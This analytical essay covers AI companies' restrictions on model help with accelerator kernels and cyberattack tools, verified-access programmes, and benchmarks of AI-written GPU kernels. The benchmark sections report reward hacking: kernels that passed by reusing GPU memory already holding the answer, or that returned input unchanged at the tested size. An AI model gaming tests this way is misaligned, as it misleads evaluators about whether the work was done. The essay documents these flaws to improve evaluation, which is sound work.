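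### Rival chips and NVIDIA's lead

NVIDIA's dominance in AI hardware rests partly on software. Engineers have spent many years tuning kernels for its chips, so a customer who buys from a competitor may get slower programs and more bugs even when the hardware is just as good. People in the industry call this advantage the CUDA moat. If AI models can write good kernels cheaply, competitors can catch up with fewer engineers. Withholding that help for uncommon chips would protect NVIDIA's advantage.

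AMD's recent work gives the argument some support. Shan and colleagues describe GEAK, an AMD agent that writes and tunes kernels, and a program named Hyperloom. Hyperloom finds the kernels that slow down a running AI service, gives them to agents such as GEAK, and accepts a new version only if the whole service gets faster. On AMD's MI355X chip, one rewritten kernel improved overall performance by about 21.8%, while work on another type stalled at a speedup of about 1.1x. AMD will soon need many more kernels because its next chip, the MI455X, uses a different instruction set, and AMD's engineers have yet to write many of the most valuable kernels for it.

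Anthropic plans to install two gigawatts of AMD chips, and its head of compute, Tom Brown, has described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. If AMD's chips counted as "non-standard", Anthropic would be limiting others' access to help that it had found very useful itself. That reading seems unlikely, since AMD sells its chips widely and publishes most of its kernels. If the term covers only rarer chips, NVIDIA's biggest competitor is unaffected, and the argument about the moat applies only to a few small chip makers and companies that design chips for their own use.

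SemiAnalysis welcomes AI-written kernels but does not think they can overcome Nvidia's CUDA advantage on their own. Competition has shifted towards running one model across many machines, which requires a dozen improvements to work together. AMD's improvements still sometimes fail when combined, and its engineers complain that they lack stable GPU clusters for testing. Access to one more AI model would not fix either problem. Chip makers also do not depend on Anthropic alone. AMD runs a contest that gives the same kernel tasks to GEAK and to coding agents from several companies, and PyTorch has published KernelFalcon's code. The limits would affect competition much more if the other leading AI companies adopted them too.

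The limit would most affect a start-up with a new chip and no tuned library. AI models have little public code for such a chip to learn from, so the difference between a very good model and a fairly good one may decide whether customers can use the product. The limit is useful to Anthropic because a careless AI developer stuck with an obscure chip would be in the same position. Anthropic could reduce the harm to the start-up by publishing a list of the chips the limit covers. The start-up would then know whether the best model would help before building its software around Claude.

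## The case for restricting attack tools and leaving performance code alone

A rule that restricted only attack tools would still let a start-up with an unusual chip ask an AI model for any kernel it needed. The reasoning behind such a rule is that an exploit, unlike a faster matrix multiplication, has a victim, the person whose computer it breaks into.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI argues for this position outright in its published rules. Nathan Lambert came close in Interconnects, where his objections did not extend to the cybersecurity filters, but he was writing about AI research in general rather than kernels. This section therefore builds the case from the companies' cybersecurity rules and the reasons they give for them.

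### What makes code an attack tool

After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, denial-of-service attacks, sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password guessing to break in, escaping from a virtual machine | Block for now |
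| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of this work, such as techniques for evading antivirus software, but it blocks these techniques anyway because they do so much harm in real attacks.

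High-risk dual use is harder to judge because security professionals do this work every day. A penetration test is a mock attack that a system's owner has agreed to, and it follows largely the same steps as a real attack. A classifier usually can't confirm the owner's permission from the request. Anthropic therefore planned to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to trusted people.

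A GPU kernel is a poor weapon by this standard because it gives an attacker no particular advantage over the owner of a target system. Both can use it for the same calculations. Kernel engineering does not appear in any of the four categories, and the nearest entry, debugging, is benign.

Password recovery is a hard case because a fast kernel helps an attacker who has stolen a database of hashes. Anthropic lists "brute force" credential attacks as high-risk dual use, but it does not explain how its classifiers should treat a fast hashing kernel on its own. A supporter of restricting only attack tools could distinguish the kernel, which can also check that files are intact, from a finished program that runs guesses against other people's accounts. Thieves could still get some useful code under this rule, but free programs already give them much the same.

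Some requests that look like GPU work would still fall under the rule, because the subject of the code matters less than what someone could do to another person's machine with it. For example, exploiting a flaw in a GPU driver could give an attacker control of the operating-system kernel. Anthropic counts both exploit development and privilege escalation (gaining more authority on a machine than one should have) as high-risk.

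What counts as a dangerous tool also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed an AI model's safeguards that month and used the model to find the flaw before anyone else could, Anthropic would rate the bypass as severe. The same bypass today would get the lowest rating, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell and the same answer from the model would provide no uplift. A company that restricts attack tools therefore has to keep comparing its models with what is freely available, or it will end up blocking things that any attacker can download.

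### Opus 5 as a working example

Claude Opus 5's rules come closest to this position. According to Anthropic, its classifiers flag requests to generate exploits, conduct penetration tests, or scan binaries (compiled programs) for vulnerabilities. Opus 5 will still scan source code for vulnerabilities, help prioritize security problems, and write secure code. It has no limits on frontier LLM development, so it will itself answer an engineer who asks for distributed training code or a kernel for an obscure accelerator. Requests for exploits go by default to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

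A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Security researchers have long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government has taken the same view. Attackers can learn from disclosure too, and some build exploits from a published report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Anthropic cites this balance of benefits as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits while allowing much of the search for flaws.

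A similar argument lies behind the different rules for source code and binaries. Anthropic's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, calls searching code for bugs a core part of secure software development. A program's developers have its source code, while outsiders often have only the binary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes binary scanning as more likely to involve malicious users.

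That is a sensible guess about most users, but it can be wrong. Anyone can read the source code of Firefox or Linux, so the rule lets attackers search it for flaws. A hospital that bought its software from a supplier may have only the binary, so the rule stops the hospital from looking for flaws even though it has good reason to.

According to Anthropic, Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but is far behind it at exploiting them. Yet the company lets Opus 5 help with finding them and blocks it from helping with exploitation. If Anthropic had considered only the model's ability, it would have had more reason to block the search for vulnerabilities. Its choice fits the idea of restricting a model according to whether its help favours attackers or defenders.

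A narrower rule interrupts fewer people. Anthropic expected the Opus 5 classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The Opus 5 system card describes the two models' safeguards as the same, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If that was the only change, much of what Fable 5's classifiers caught must have been work on source code.

Anthropic has also reduced interruptions on its Fable models while still blocking penetration testing and exploit generation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic is the source of both that figure and the claim that the safeguards are as robust as before.

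The Opus 5 rules are weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes, because the company has never said they mean kernel code is harmless. They show that a company can sell a strong model with limits on attack tools and none on performance code, but Anthropic dropped that combination with Opus 5.5.

The rules also give no reason to think that classifiers can identify attack tools more easily than performance code. Cybersecurity is not among the three subjects where Anthropic claims its lowest false-positive rates, so its rate there must be higher. Restricting only attack tools would avoid mistakes about kernels but keep the limits where the company's classifiers make more mistakes.

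### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, uses a similar system with three levels. Everyone with access to OpenAI's main models gets standard safeguards, intended for reviewing code for security, patching it and working out how somebody might attack a system. Approved defenders can use Daybreak Blue, under which some models refuse less. Daybreak Red is for organisations that do authorised penetration testing, red teaming (playing the attacker to test a defence) and exploit development. It also gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber.

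OpenAI's details are hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI describes the uses it intends for each level but does not list what its standard models refuse. For example, an outsider can't tell whether a standard model would scan a binary. Both companies still allow everyone to do everyday secure programming and limit building exploits to organisations they have checked.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI bases the strictness of its rules on the model as well as the request, and it is more careful with its stronger models. GPT-6 Sol refuses less under Daybreak Blue, but GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and the Astra models keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red. OpenAI was working on extending the looser safeguards for Astra to Blue users.

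OpenAI's help articles on Daybreak cover only cybersecurity. They do not mention GPU kernels, accelerators or any limit on building AI models, though OpenAI could have such a limit in another policy. Its cybersecurity rules appear compatible with leaving performance code alone, but OpenAI has not argued for doing so.

### Who gets verified access

Restricting attack tools would do a lot of damage if it also stopped the people who defend against attacks. Mozilla, for instance, used a restricted Mythos model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to R&D World. The companies address this through verified access, in which a user proves who they are and what they do, and the company loosens the safeguards for that work.

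Anthropic had a single level of verified access until October 2026. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three levels, which cover recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. Anthropic's November launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), directs organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research to this programme and its counterpart for life scientists.

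| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations |
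| Most restricted level | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval |
| Effect on limits for accelerator code | None | Not mentioned |

Verification does not remove every limit. At all three levels, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything the user says has a malicious purpose. OpenAI forbids work on systems the user neither owns nor has permission to test. Both companies warn that approved users will still get some refusals.

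The lower boundary is also unclear. Anthropic counts taking malware apart as benign on Fable 5 but also lists malware analysis as a use of Defense Access. A security analyst may not know whether to apply for it until a classifier has blocked something.

### What the checks cost

An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and declares that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys (the codes that let its software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the organisation must use a login method that resists phishing and stop using long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

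Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A penetration testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A small firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply public information about its services and recent evidence of its work. The target for a decision is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government and sets no target for a decision.

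These rules are hardest on freelancers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance tester has to apply as a business, and may need a second certified tester if the business has no credentials of its own. A large bank's testing team will find the same paperwork tedious but manageable.

OpenAI places more requirements on the individual's account. To get Daybreak Blue, a person must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a passkey kept on a phone or in a password manager. The required security setting turns off password login, and anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

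Users can also lose access because of OpenAI's own mistakes. It once removed access from some Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked the users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get access back.

Restricting attack tools can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption. Its approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for clients. OpenAI bars approved users from extending Daybreak to their customers.

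Anthropic can serve many defenders more easily by giving them a model's results without access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. With Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers on the Enterprise plan choose a code repository, Mythos 5 scans it, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They cannot ask Mythos for an exploit, and they don't need to join the verification programme.

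Restricting attack tools works because a company can provide a patch and withhold the exploit. But a hospital and a careless AI developer may want the same GPU kernel, so the company has to judge the customer, provide the kernel to everyone or refuse it to everyone.

### No equivalent for accelerator code

Anthropic lists verification programmes only for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and the cybersecurity programme doesn't lift the limits on accelerator code, because it "adjusts only our cyber safeguards". A team with Specialized Access could use Opus 5.5 to test the defences of an interbank payment system. If the same team asked for a kernel on an accelerator that the frontier LLM limits cover, Opus 5 would answer instead of Opus 5.5.

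Anyone who thinks attack tools are the serious hazard will find that arrangement backwards. Anthropic could reply that the safeguards address different dangers, and that a team's skill at testing banks is no evidence of how carefully it would train a powerful model. A programme that judged customers' safety practices would also need different evidence. A penetration tester can produce the system owner's written permission, but nobody needs permission to write a kernel, and careful training practices are much harder to check than a certificate.

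### The problem of faster AI development

A rule limited to attack tools does not address Anthropic's main worry about accelerators. Under the Opus 5 rules, a laboratory with weak safeguards can get help with its training software and kernels as freely as anyone else. If that help speeds the development of dangerous models, blocking exploits will not prevent that.

The two worries are also harder to separate than the rule assumes. Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model still improved a good deal at them because it had become more capable in general. Similarly, a laboratory that used Claude's kernels to train a stronger model might make it better at cyberattacks without trying to, and Anthropic's exploit classifiers would have no effect on that model. Someone who cares only about cyberattacks therefore has some reason to care who gets help with AI development.

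Supporters of restricting only attack tools can point out that a faster kernel leads to harm only after several steps. The kernel has to make training noticeably cheaper, and the developer has to use the savings to build a more capable model and then release it without adequate safeguards. The developer could also have got the kernel from its own engineers or another company's model. An exploit, by contrast, can do harm as soon as somebody runs it against a vulnerable machine.

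This is a good reason to put attack tools first, but not necessarily to ignore accelerators. One poorly protected model could help thousands of attackers, so even a small contribution to building it might matter.

The two policies currently differ less in practice than in principle, because in Anthropic's apps Opus 5 still answers the kernel requests that Opus 5.5 declines. The gap would be much larger if Anthropic extended the limit to Opus 5 or replaced the fallback with a refusal.

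## How well AI models write GPU kernels

If a model writes poor kernels, limiting its help with them slows nobody down and barely affects ordinary users. As its kernels approach what an expert would write, limits could protect more but would also hinder ordinary users more. Published results range from speedups of hundreds of times to kernels slower than the free code they replace. Most of that range comes from what each test compares the kernels with and how strictly it checks them.

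### How a kernel benchmark works

KernelBench, published by Ouyang and colleagues in February 2025, set the pattern for measuring how well models write GPU kernels. In each of its 250 tasks, the model receives a short working PyTorch program and has to write a faster replacement. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, another hundred chain several operations, and the last fifty are complete neural networks. Chains leave more room for improvement because PyTorch normally runs a separate kernel for each operation and writes the result to the GPU's main memory in between. Combining the whole chain into one kernel, called fusion, avoids writing and rereading those intermediate results.

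The test program runs the original and the replacement on the same five sets of random numbers. If the outputs match within a small tolerance, it times both over repeated runs to get the speedup. A speedup below 1 means the new kernel is slower.

KernelBench's main score, fast_p, is the share of all tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. Six of its kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 3.0. The other four give wrong answers and count as failures, even though one of them runs 50 times as fast as the PyTorch code.

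Many studies instead report an average speedup, usually a geometric mean. The geometric mean of n speedups is the nth root of their product, so a kernel that runs twice as fast and one that runs half as fast cancel out. The ten kernels in the example score as follows.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fast_0 (correct at any speed) | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| fast_1 (correct and faster than PyTorch) | 3 of 10 | 30% |
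| fast_2 (correct and more than twice as fast) | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Average over correct kernels | Sixth root of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 3.0 | 1.05 |
| Average if the user keeps the old code whenever the new kernel is wrong or slower | Tenth root of 1.2 × 1.5 × 3.0 | 1.18 |

The last average is a fair measure of what a user gains, since nobody has to install a slow kernel. But it can never fall below 1, so it doesn't show how often the model fails.

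### The results of February 2025

The models available at the time did badly on KernelBench. DeepSeek's R1 beat PyTorch on 12% of the single operations, 36% of the chains and 2% of the complete networks. OpenAI's o1 did so on 10%, 24% and 12%. Many kernels failed to compile or crashed, and many of those that ran gave wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too few examples, since CUDA makes up only 0.073% of a popular collection of open-source code. When they let the models see the errors and timings and try again, the best scores rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

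In the same month, METR argued that the low scores partly reflected how little effort had gone into getting good work out of the models. It first cleaned up the test by removing 45 of the 250 tasks, including some whose answer barely depended on the input. One example is the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into proportions adding up to one. The average is the same for every list of a given length, so a kernel could skip the computation and return a constant. METR also added 14 harder tasks based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

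METR then built an agent that kept eight attempts running at once, for up to 300 attempts per task. New attempts often built on an earlier success. METR let each agent spend up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original work. The three models from the original study reached an average speedup of 1.81, up from 1.05 under the old method. OpenAI's newer o3-mini also reached 1.81 by itself, and taking the best kernel from any model gave 2.01. These averages count a failure as 1, the generous rule in the last row of the table.

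The same models therefore looked almost useless or quite useful, depending on the budget and software they were given. METR calculated that optimising a program with o3-mini paid for itself once the program had run for about 27 hours on an H100, one of NVIDIA's AI chips. A human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one makes sense only for a much longer job. The models were already a real help to small projects with no such engineer.

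The kernels written by METR's agents still fell well short of expert work. The starting programs were plain PyTorch, each ran on a single GPU, and METR didn't ask human engineers to attempt the same tasks. The agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a kernel by leading human experts, to new constraints. METR also estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimising each model design for use. It nonetheless kept its agent's source code private because of proliferation concerns, an early case of treating kernel writing as dual use.

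One of METR's fastest results turned out to be spurious. The test program had run the original code first, leaving the right answer in a block of GPU memory, and then released the block. The AI-written kernel asked for a new block to hold its output. PyTorch can hand out a block without clearing it, and METR believes the kernel received the one that still contained the answer, which would let it pass the test almost instantly without doing any work. METR noticed because the result was far too fast, and removed the kernel by hand.

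The same weakness affected results from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, that month. It announced AI-written kernels with speedups of around 100 times, then withdrew the claim after it emerged that the largest speedups came from reused memory. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task. It can happen without any intent by the model, because a system that makes hundreds of attempts and keeps the fastest will tend to keep those that exploit flaws in the timing.

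### Anthropic's kernel task

Very large speedups can also be genuine and still be weak evidence of expertise. Unless the new kernel does less arithmetic, a program that already runs at half its hardware roofline can become at most twice as fast, and a 200-fold speedup is possible only if the original ran at 0.5% of the roofline or less. The 1,932-fold speedup in NVIDIA's array tutorial came from such a slow baseline, and a beginner can reproduce it by following the instructions.

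Anthropic includes a kernel task in the safety tests it runs before releasing a model, and its published speedups on that task reach into the hundreds. The task helps establish whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that scored below thresholds Anthropic had set in advance was clearly not that capable, so the company could rule out the danger without further study.

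That method had stopped working by February 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model had roughly reached the thresholds. The score on the kernel task also depended on the scaffold, the software that runs the model's code and feeds the results back to it. With the same model, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the standard scaffold's result.

The thresholds were designed to rule out the ability to replace a researcher, so passing them did not show that Opus 4.6 had it. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's impressions of how the model handled longer, messier work. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at the company. The kernel task is now too easy to distinguish strong models from each other, so measuring how good their kernels are requires tests with harder comparisons.

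### A fairer starting point

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the original 250 tasks and found that the PyTorch programs used for comparison had been running slower than they could have. Recent NVIDIA chips contain tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers much faster than the ordinary units do. One line of code makes PyTorch use them for matrix multiplication, with slightly lower precision, but the standard test left that setting off. A model could therefore score a large speedup by calling NVIDIA's own library with the setting on.

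The second problem was that the test inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1. One task asked for a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. When the input had exactly the size used in the test, GPT-5.5's kernel simply returned it. This was the right answer because the test had no negative numbers, and the kernel scored a speedup of 374. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that enlarged the inputs, shrank them and reversed their signs. The reversed signs exposed most of the shortcuts.

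With both the faster baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its typical kernel was slower than PyTorch. It was still the best of the seven models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.60. The faster baseline alone changed the result on 21.2% of tasks, the hidden tests alone on 11.6%, and both on 2.4%. This suggests that an unfair comparison had inflated the old scores more than cheating had.

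These figures understate what the models can do. Each model wrote five kernels per task without seeing any errors or timings, and Zhang and colleagues kept the fastest correct one. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. In a further test, the programs used a number format for which PyTorch turns on the tensor cores by default, and fusion gave GPT-5.5 an average speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations. The models had learned to use fusion effectively, but it doesn't help much when most of the running time is spent on a matrix multiplication that NVIDIA's library already does well.

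Faster kernels can also use more memory, which the original benchmark ignored. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory at their peak than the PyTorch program. Because a large model may fill most of a GPU's memory, such a kernel can be fast in a test but unusable in a real service.

### Kernels from a working service

PyTorch is a modest baseline for a company that already employs kernel engineers. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators that run AI models for users. Its benchmark, Atrex-Bench, has 30 operations in 440 sizes and weights each operation by its share of GPU time. The weighting matters because five operations account for about 64% of that time.

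Atrex-Bench scores a kernel by the fraction of the hardware roofline it reaches. GPT-5.5, the best of the six coding agents, reached 10.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 5.9%, though both wrote correct kernels for more than 90% of the cases. Opus 4.7 reached a median of about 21% on operations limited by memory speed but only 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic. Memory-limited operations often need only a good access pattern, while arithmetic-limited ones require scheduling the work so that the chip's matrix units never wait for data, which the agents mostly failed to do.

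Human kernels do not reach the roofline either, so the 10.7% is better than it sounds. On the median operation, Opus 4.7's kernel ran at 0.99 times the speed of the production kernel, and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.85 times. Since Opus 4.7 nearly matched the production kernels while reaching only about a tenth of the roofline on a typical operation, many of those kernels must also be far below it. No agent beat the production kernels overall.

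The test was also unusually hard, because it ran mainly on a non-NVIDIA chip and the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language that barely appears in models' training data. Atrex-Bench is therefore the closest published test of the situation that worries Anthropic, in which a developer with an unusual chip asks a model for kernels nobody has written. Models from mid-2026 produced usable first versions, but these fell short on the heavy arithmetic that takes up most of the GPU time.

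Several agents avoided the unfamiliar language. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the cases but spent only 43.8% of its running time in FlyDSL code, because it often called PyTorch or a ready-made kernel from the chip's software. A user with a well-supported chip might not mind, but someone with a new chip would have no ready-made kernels to call.

### Silent errors

A kernel that runs but returns slightly wrong numbers may stay in a program because the error is harder to notice than a crash. On Atrex-Bench, 257 of the 2,640 combinations of agent and test case, about one in ten, ended with a kernel that ran normally and gave output of the right size and type but with the wrong values. Yang and colleagues caught these errors with five rounds of random inputs, but errors that such a test misses are more worrying.

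*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) examines errors that the usual tests can miss because they try each kernel on inputs of only one size. One of its kernels computes a softmax in fixed-size blocks and has to fill any empty places in the last block with minus infinity, which gives them no weight. The faulty version fills them with zero, which does carry weight. With a block of eight places and a list of three zeros, each number should get a third of the total, but the faulty kernel gives each an eighth. A list of 256 numbers fills its blocks exactly, so the faulty kernel gives correct answers.

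Sarkar wrote 15 correct kernels and planted typical mistakes in nine more. All nine faulty kernels passed a standard single-size test. They all failed a stricter test with varied sizes and a more precise reference calculation, which every correct kernel passed. Sarkar's faulty softmax passed all ten trials on ordinary sizes but failed six of ten on awkward ones, such as lists of three numbers.

He chose the mistakes himself, so the experiment shows what a weak test can miss, but not how often models make these errors. Some of the planted mistakes also look too large for a sensible test to miss. One kernel leaves out a factor of one half, which doubles every answer. METR gives KernelBench's tolerance as 0.01, which would normally expose an error that size. The softmax example is stronger evidence, because a test that never tries a size that triggers the mistake will miss it at any tolerance.

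Testing a kernel carefully requires some tests that vary the input size and others that vary the input values. Varying the size would not have caught GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, because the kernel took the shortcut only at the size used in the test and computed the answer properly at every other size. Sarkar's softmax would pass the hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified, which change the values but keep the size.

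*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited 716 kernels from seven collections to measure how many faulty ones get past the checkers that researchers now use. The audit checks whether a kernel gives the right answers, whether it does the work itself when the task forbids handing it to a library, and whether the timer covers all of the work. Of the kernels that an existing checker had accepted and the audit could judge, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the checker.

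The figure of more than half isn't the error rate of AI-written kernels, because the collections include kernels that the researchers built to test the audit. Many of the failures are also violations of rules about libraries, and a kernel can break those rules and still give correct answers. The audit is so cautious that it is hard to use. In a second experiment with 232 tasks, it approved a kernel for only 62, and at most two of those kernels were bad. The existing checkers approved kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, and 15% to 41% of their choices were bad. An engineer who wants a reliable kernel today has to either accept that the audit will approve nothing for many tasks or inspect the doubtful kernels personally.

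This affects uplift as well as quality because an expert can spot a suspicious speedup or think of an awkward input size, while a novice has to trust the test. The same model therefore gives the expert more usable kernels.

### The newest models

Scores rose quickly during 2026. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a May study, tested models on 176 tasks across six kinds of GPU. The tasks used Triton, a language for writing kernels in Python, whose compiler handles many hardware details. The study reported that models allowed to revise their kernels mostly made small repairs. More kernels passed, but the repaired ones tended to be weaker, and the researchers called speed a separate, unsolved problem.

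By September, one model could match the Triton compiler on at least one important kernel. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) tested models on translating Triton kernels directly into PTX. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4's code ran at 0.73 times the speed of the compiler's, GPT-5.5's at 0.87 times and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.97 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first to match the compiler, at 1.00 times. Triton is already very good at this kernel, so matching it is a strong result, although it covers only one kind of computation.

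*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI models with human experts. Its 26 tasks come mostly from the software that trains and runs language models. For each task, the researchers chose an expert-written kernel for comparison, from projects such as FlashAttention. An agent had 350 turns to write its own version in Triton on NVIDIA's B200 chip, with access to timings and profiling tools but not to the expert code.

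One task shows why these kernels are hard to write. Muon is a method for updating a neural network's weights during training, and part of it repeatedly multiplies a wide matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers. The obvious program rewrites that large matrix at each of five steps. The expert design combines several steps using a smaller square matrix, 4,096 on each side, then applies the result to the large matrix in a single multiplication. Because rounding errors build up, the design does this for only two steps at a time, updating the large matrix before starting again. Tuning the obvious program would not lead to this design, because the saving comes from rearranging the mathematics.

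GPT-6 Astra's 26 kernels were all correct and, on average, faster than the experts'. They scored 2.68 and the expert kernels scored 2.33, where 1 is the speed of the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 produced for each task. The other models were well behind the experts. A company could truthfully report that Astra's kernels were 1.15 times as fast as the expert kernels, 2.68 times as fast as Fable 5's first correct kernels, or about 48 times as fast as the PyTorch programs.

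| Test and source | Model | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench-Verified (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | PyTorch using tensor cores | 0.88 |
| Atrex-Bench (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | Kernels already in service | 0.85 |
| Atrex-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kernels already in service | 0.99 |
| *AI as a Compiler* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Triton compiler, one kernel | 0.97 |
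| *AI as a Compiler* | GPT-6 Astra | Triton compiler, one kernel | 1.00 |
| D2K-Bench (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Published expert kernels | 0.56 |
| D2K-Bench | Claude Opus 4.8 | Published expert kernels | 0.59 |
| D2K-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | Published expert kernels | 1.15 |

The D2K-Bench rows divide each model's score by the experts' score. The table's rows come from different tasks and chips, so together they show a trend only loosely, but the newer model clearly does better in each of the last two tests. The table has no scores for Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, so it can't show how much kernel quality is lost in a fallback from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.

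Astra's lead over the experts needs some qualification, because the experts wrote their kernels for general use, while the agent knew the exact sizes that the test would time and had 350 turns to tune for them. The experts' kernels also come from well-known projects, several of them open source, so Astra may have learned some of the designs in training. Even so, a general-purpose model now produces kernels in the same class as the experts', whereas METR's agents of February 2025 failed to adapt a published expert kernel.

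The researchers also ran every task again with written advice on the algorithm, data movement and hardware use, but no expert code. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 1.38 to 2.31, almost level with the experts, and Astra's rose to 3.33. Poor ideas, as well as poor implementation, had evidently held back the weaker models. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in a small trial, in which an agent with a library of optimisation notes beat the production kernels on both attention operations it tried. They have released the library publicly.

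These results complicate any attempt to control AI help with kernels by restricting only the best models. A skilled engineer who already knows the right design can get a near-expert kernel from a model like Opus 4.8, which has no limits on this work. Restricting the strongest models would mainly affect people who don't know the design, because those models matter most to them.

### What would show expert-level kernel writing

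Existing research lacks a direct contest in which an experienced kernel engineer and a model get the same new problem, chip and amount of time. Nobody should have published a good kernel for the problem, so that neither could rely on memory. Someone else would then test both kernels on hidden inputs of varied values and sizes, check that neither called a library to do the work, and time them inside a complete program running across many GPUs. If the model matched or beat the engineer on most of a large set of such problems, and its kernels needed no repairs afterwards, it would be fair to call it an expert.

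New hardware regularly creates such problems. AMD, for example, still needs kernels for its MI455X. No benchmark has yet measured whether a model could write those kernels within days of getting access to the chip, and well enough that AMD's own specialists could not improve them much after weeks of trying.

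## Whether faster kernels speed up AI development

Even a kernel that is faster than an expert's speeds up only the part of the program that uses it. Training a model also involves running many other kernels, moving data between chips, and waiting for people to decide what to try next. The effect of a faster kernel on AI development therefore depends on how much time was spent waiting for the kernel it replaces to run.

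### The limit on whole-program gains

Suppose one kernel takes a share f of a program's running time and then becomes s times faster. Its part of the time shrinks to f/s, while the rest, 1 − f, stays the same. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup of the whole program:

```
speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)
```

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, limits how much a faster kernel can speed up a whole job. If a job runs for 100 hours and spends 40 of them in one kernel, making that kernel twice as fast cuts the job to 80 hours. This speedup of 1.25 lets the owner do as much work as 25% more chips would, assuming the extra chips could share the work perfectly. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the other 60 hours would remain, so improving it can't speed up the job by more than 100/60, or about 1.67.

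| Speedup of the kernel | Length of the job | Speedup of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 94.8 hours | 1.06 |
| 2 | 80 hours | 1.25 |
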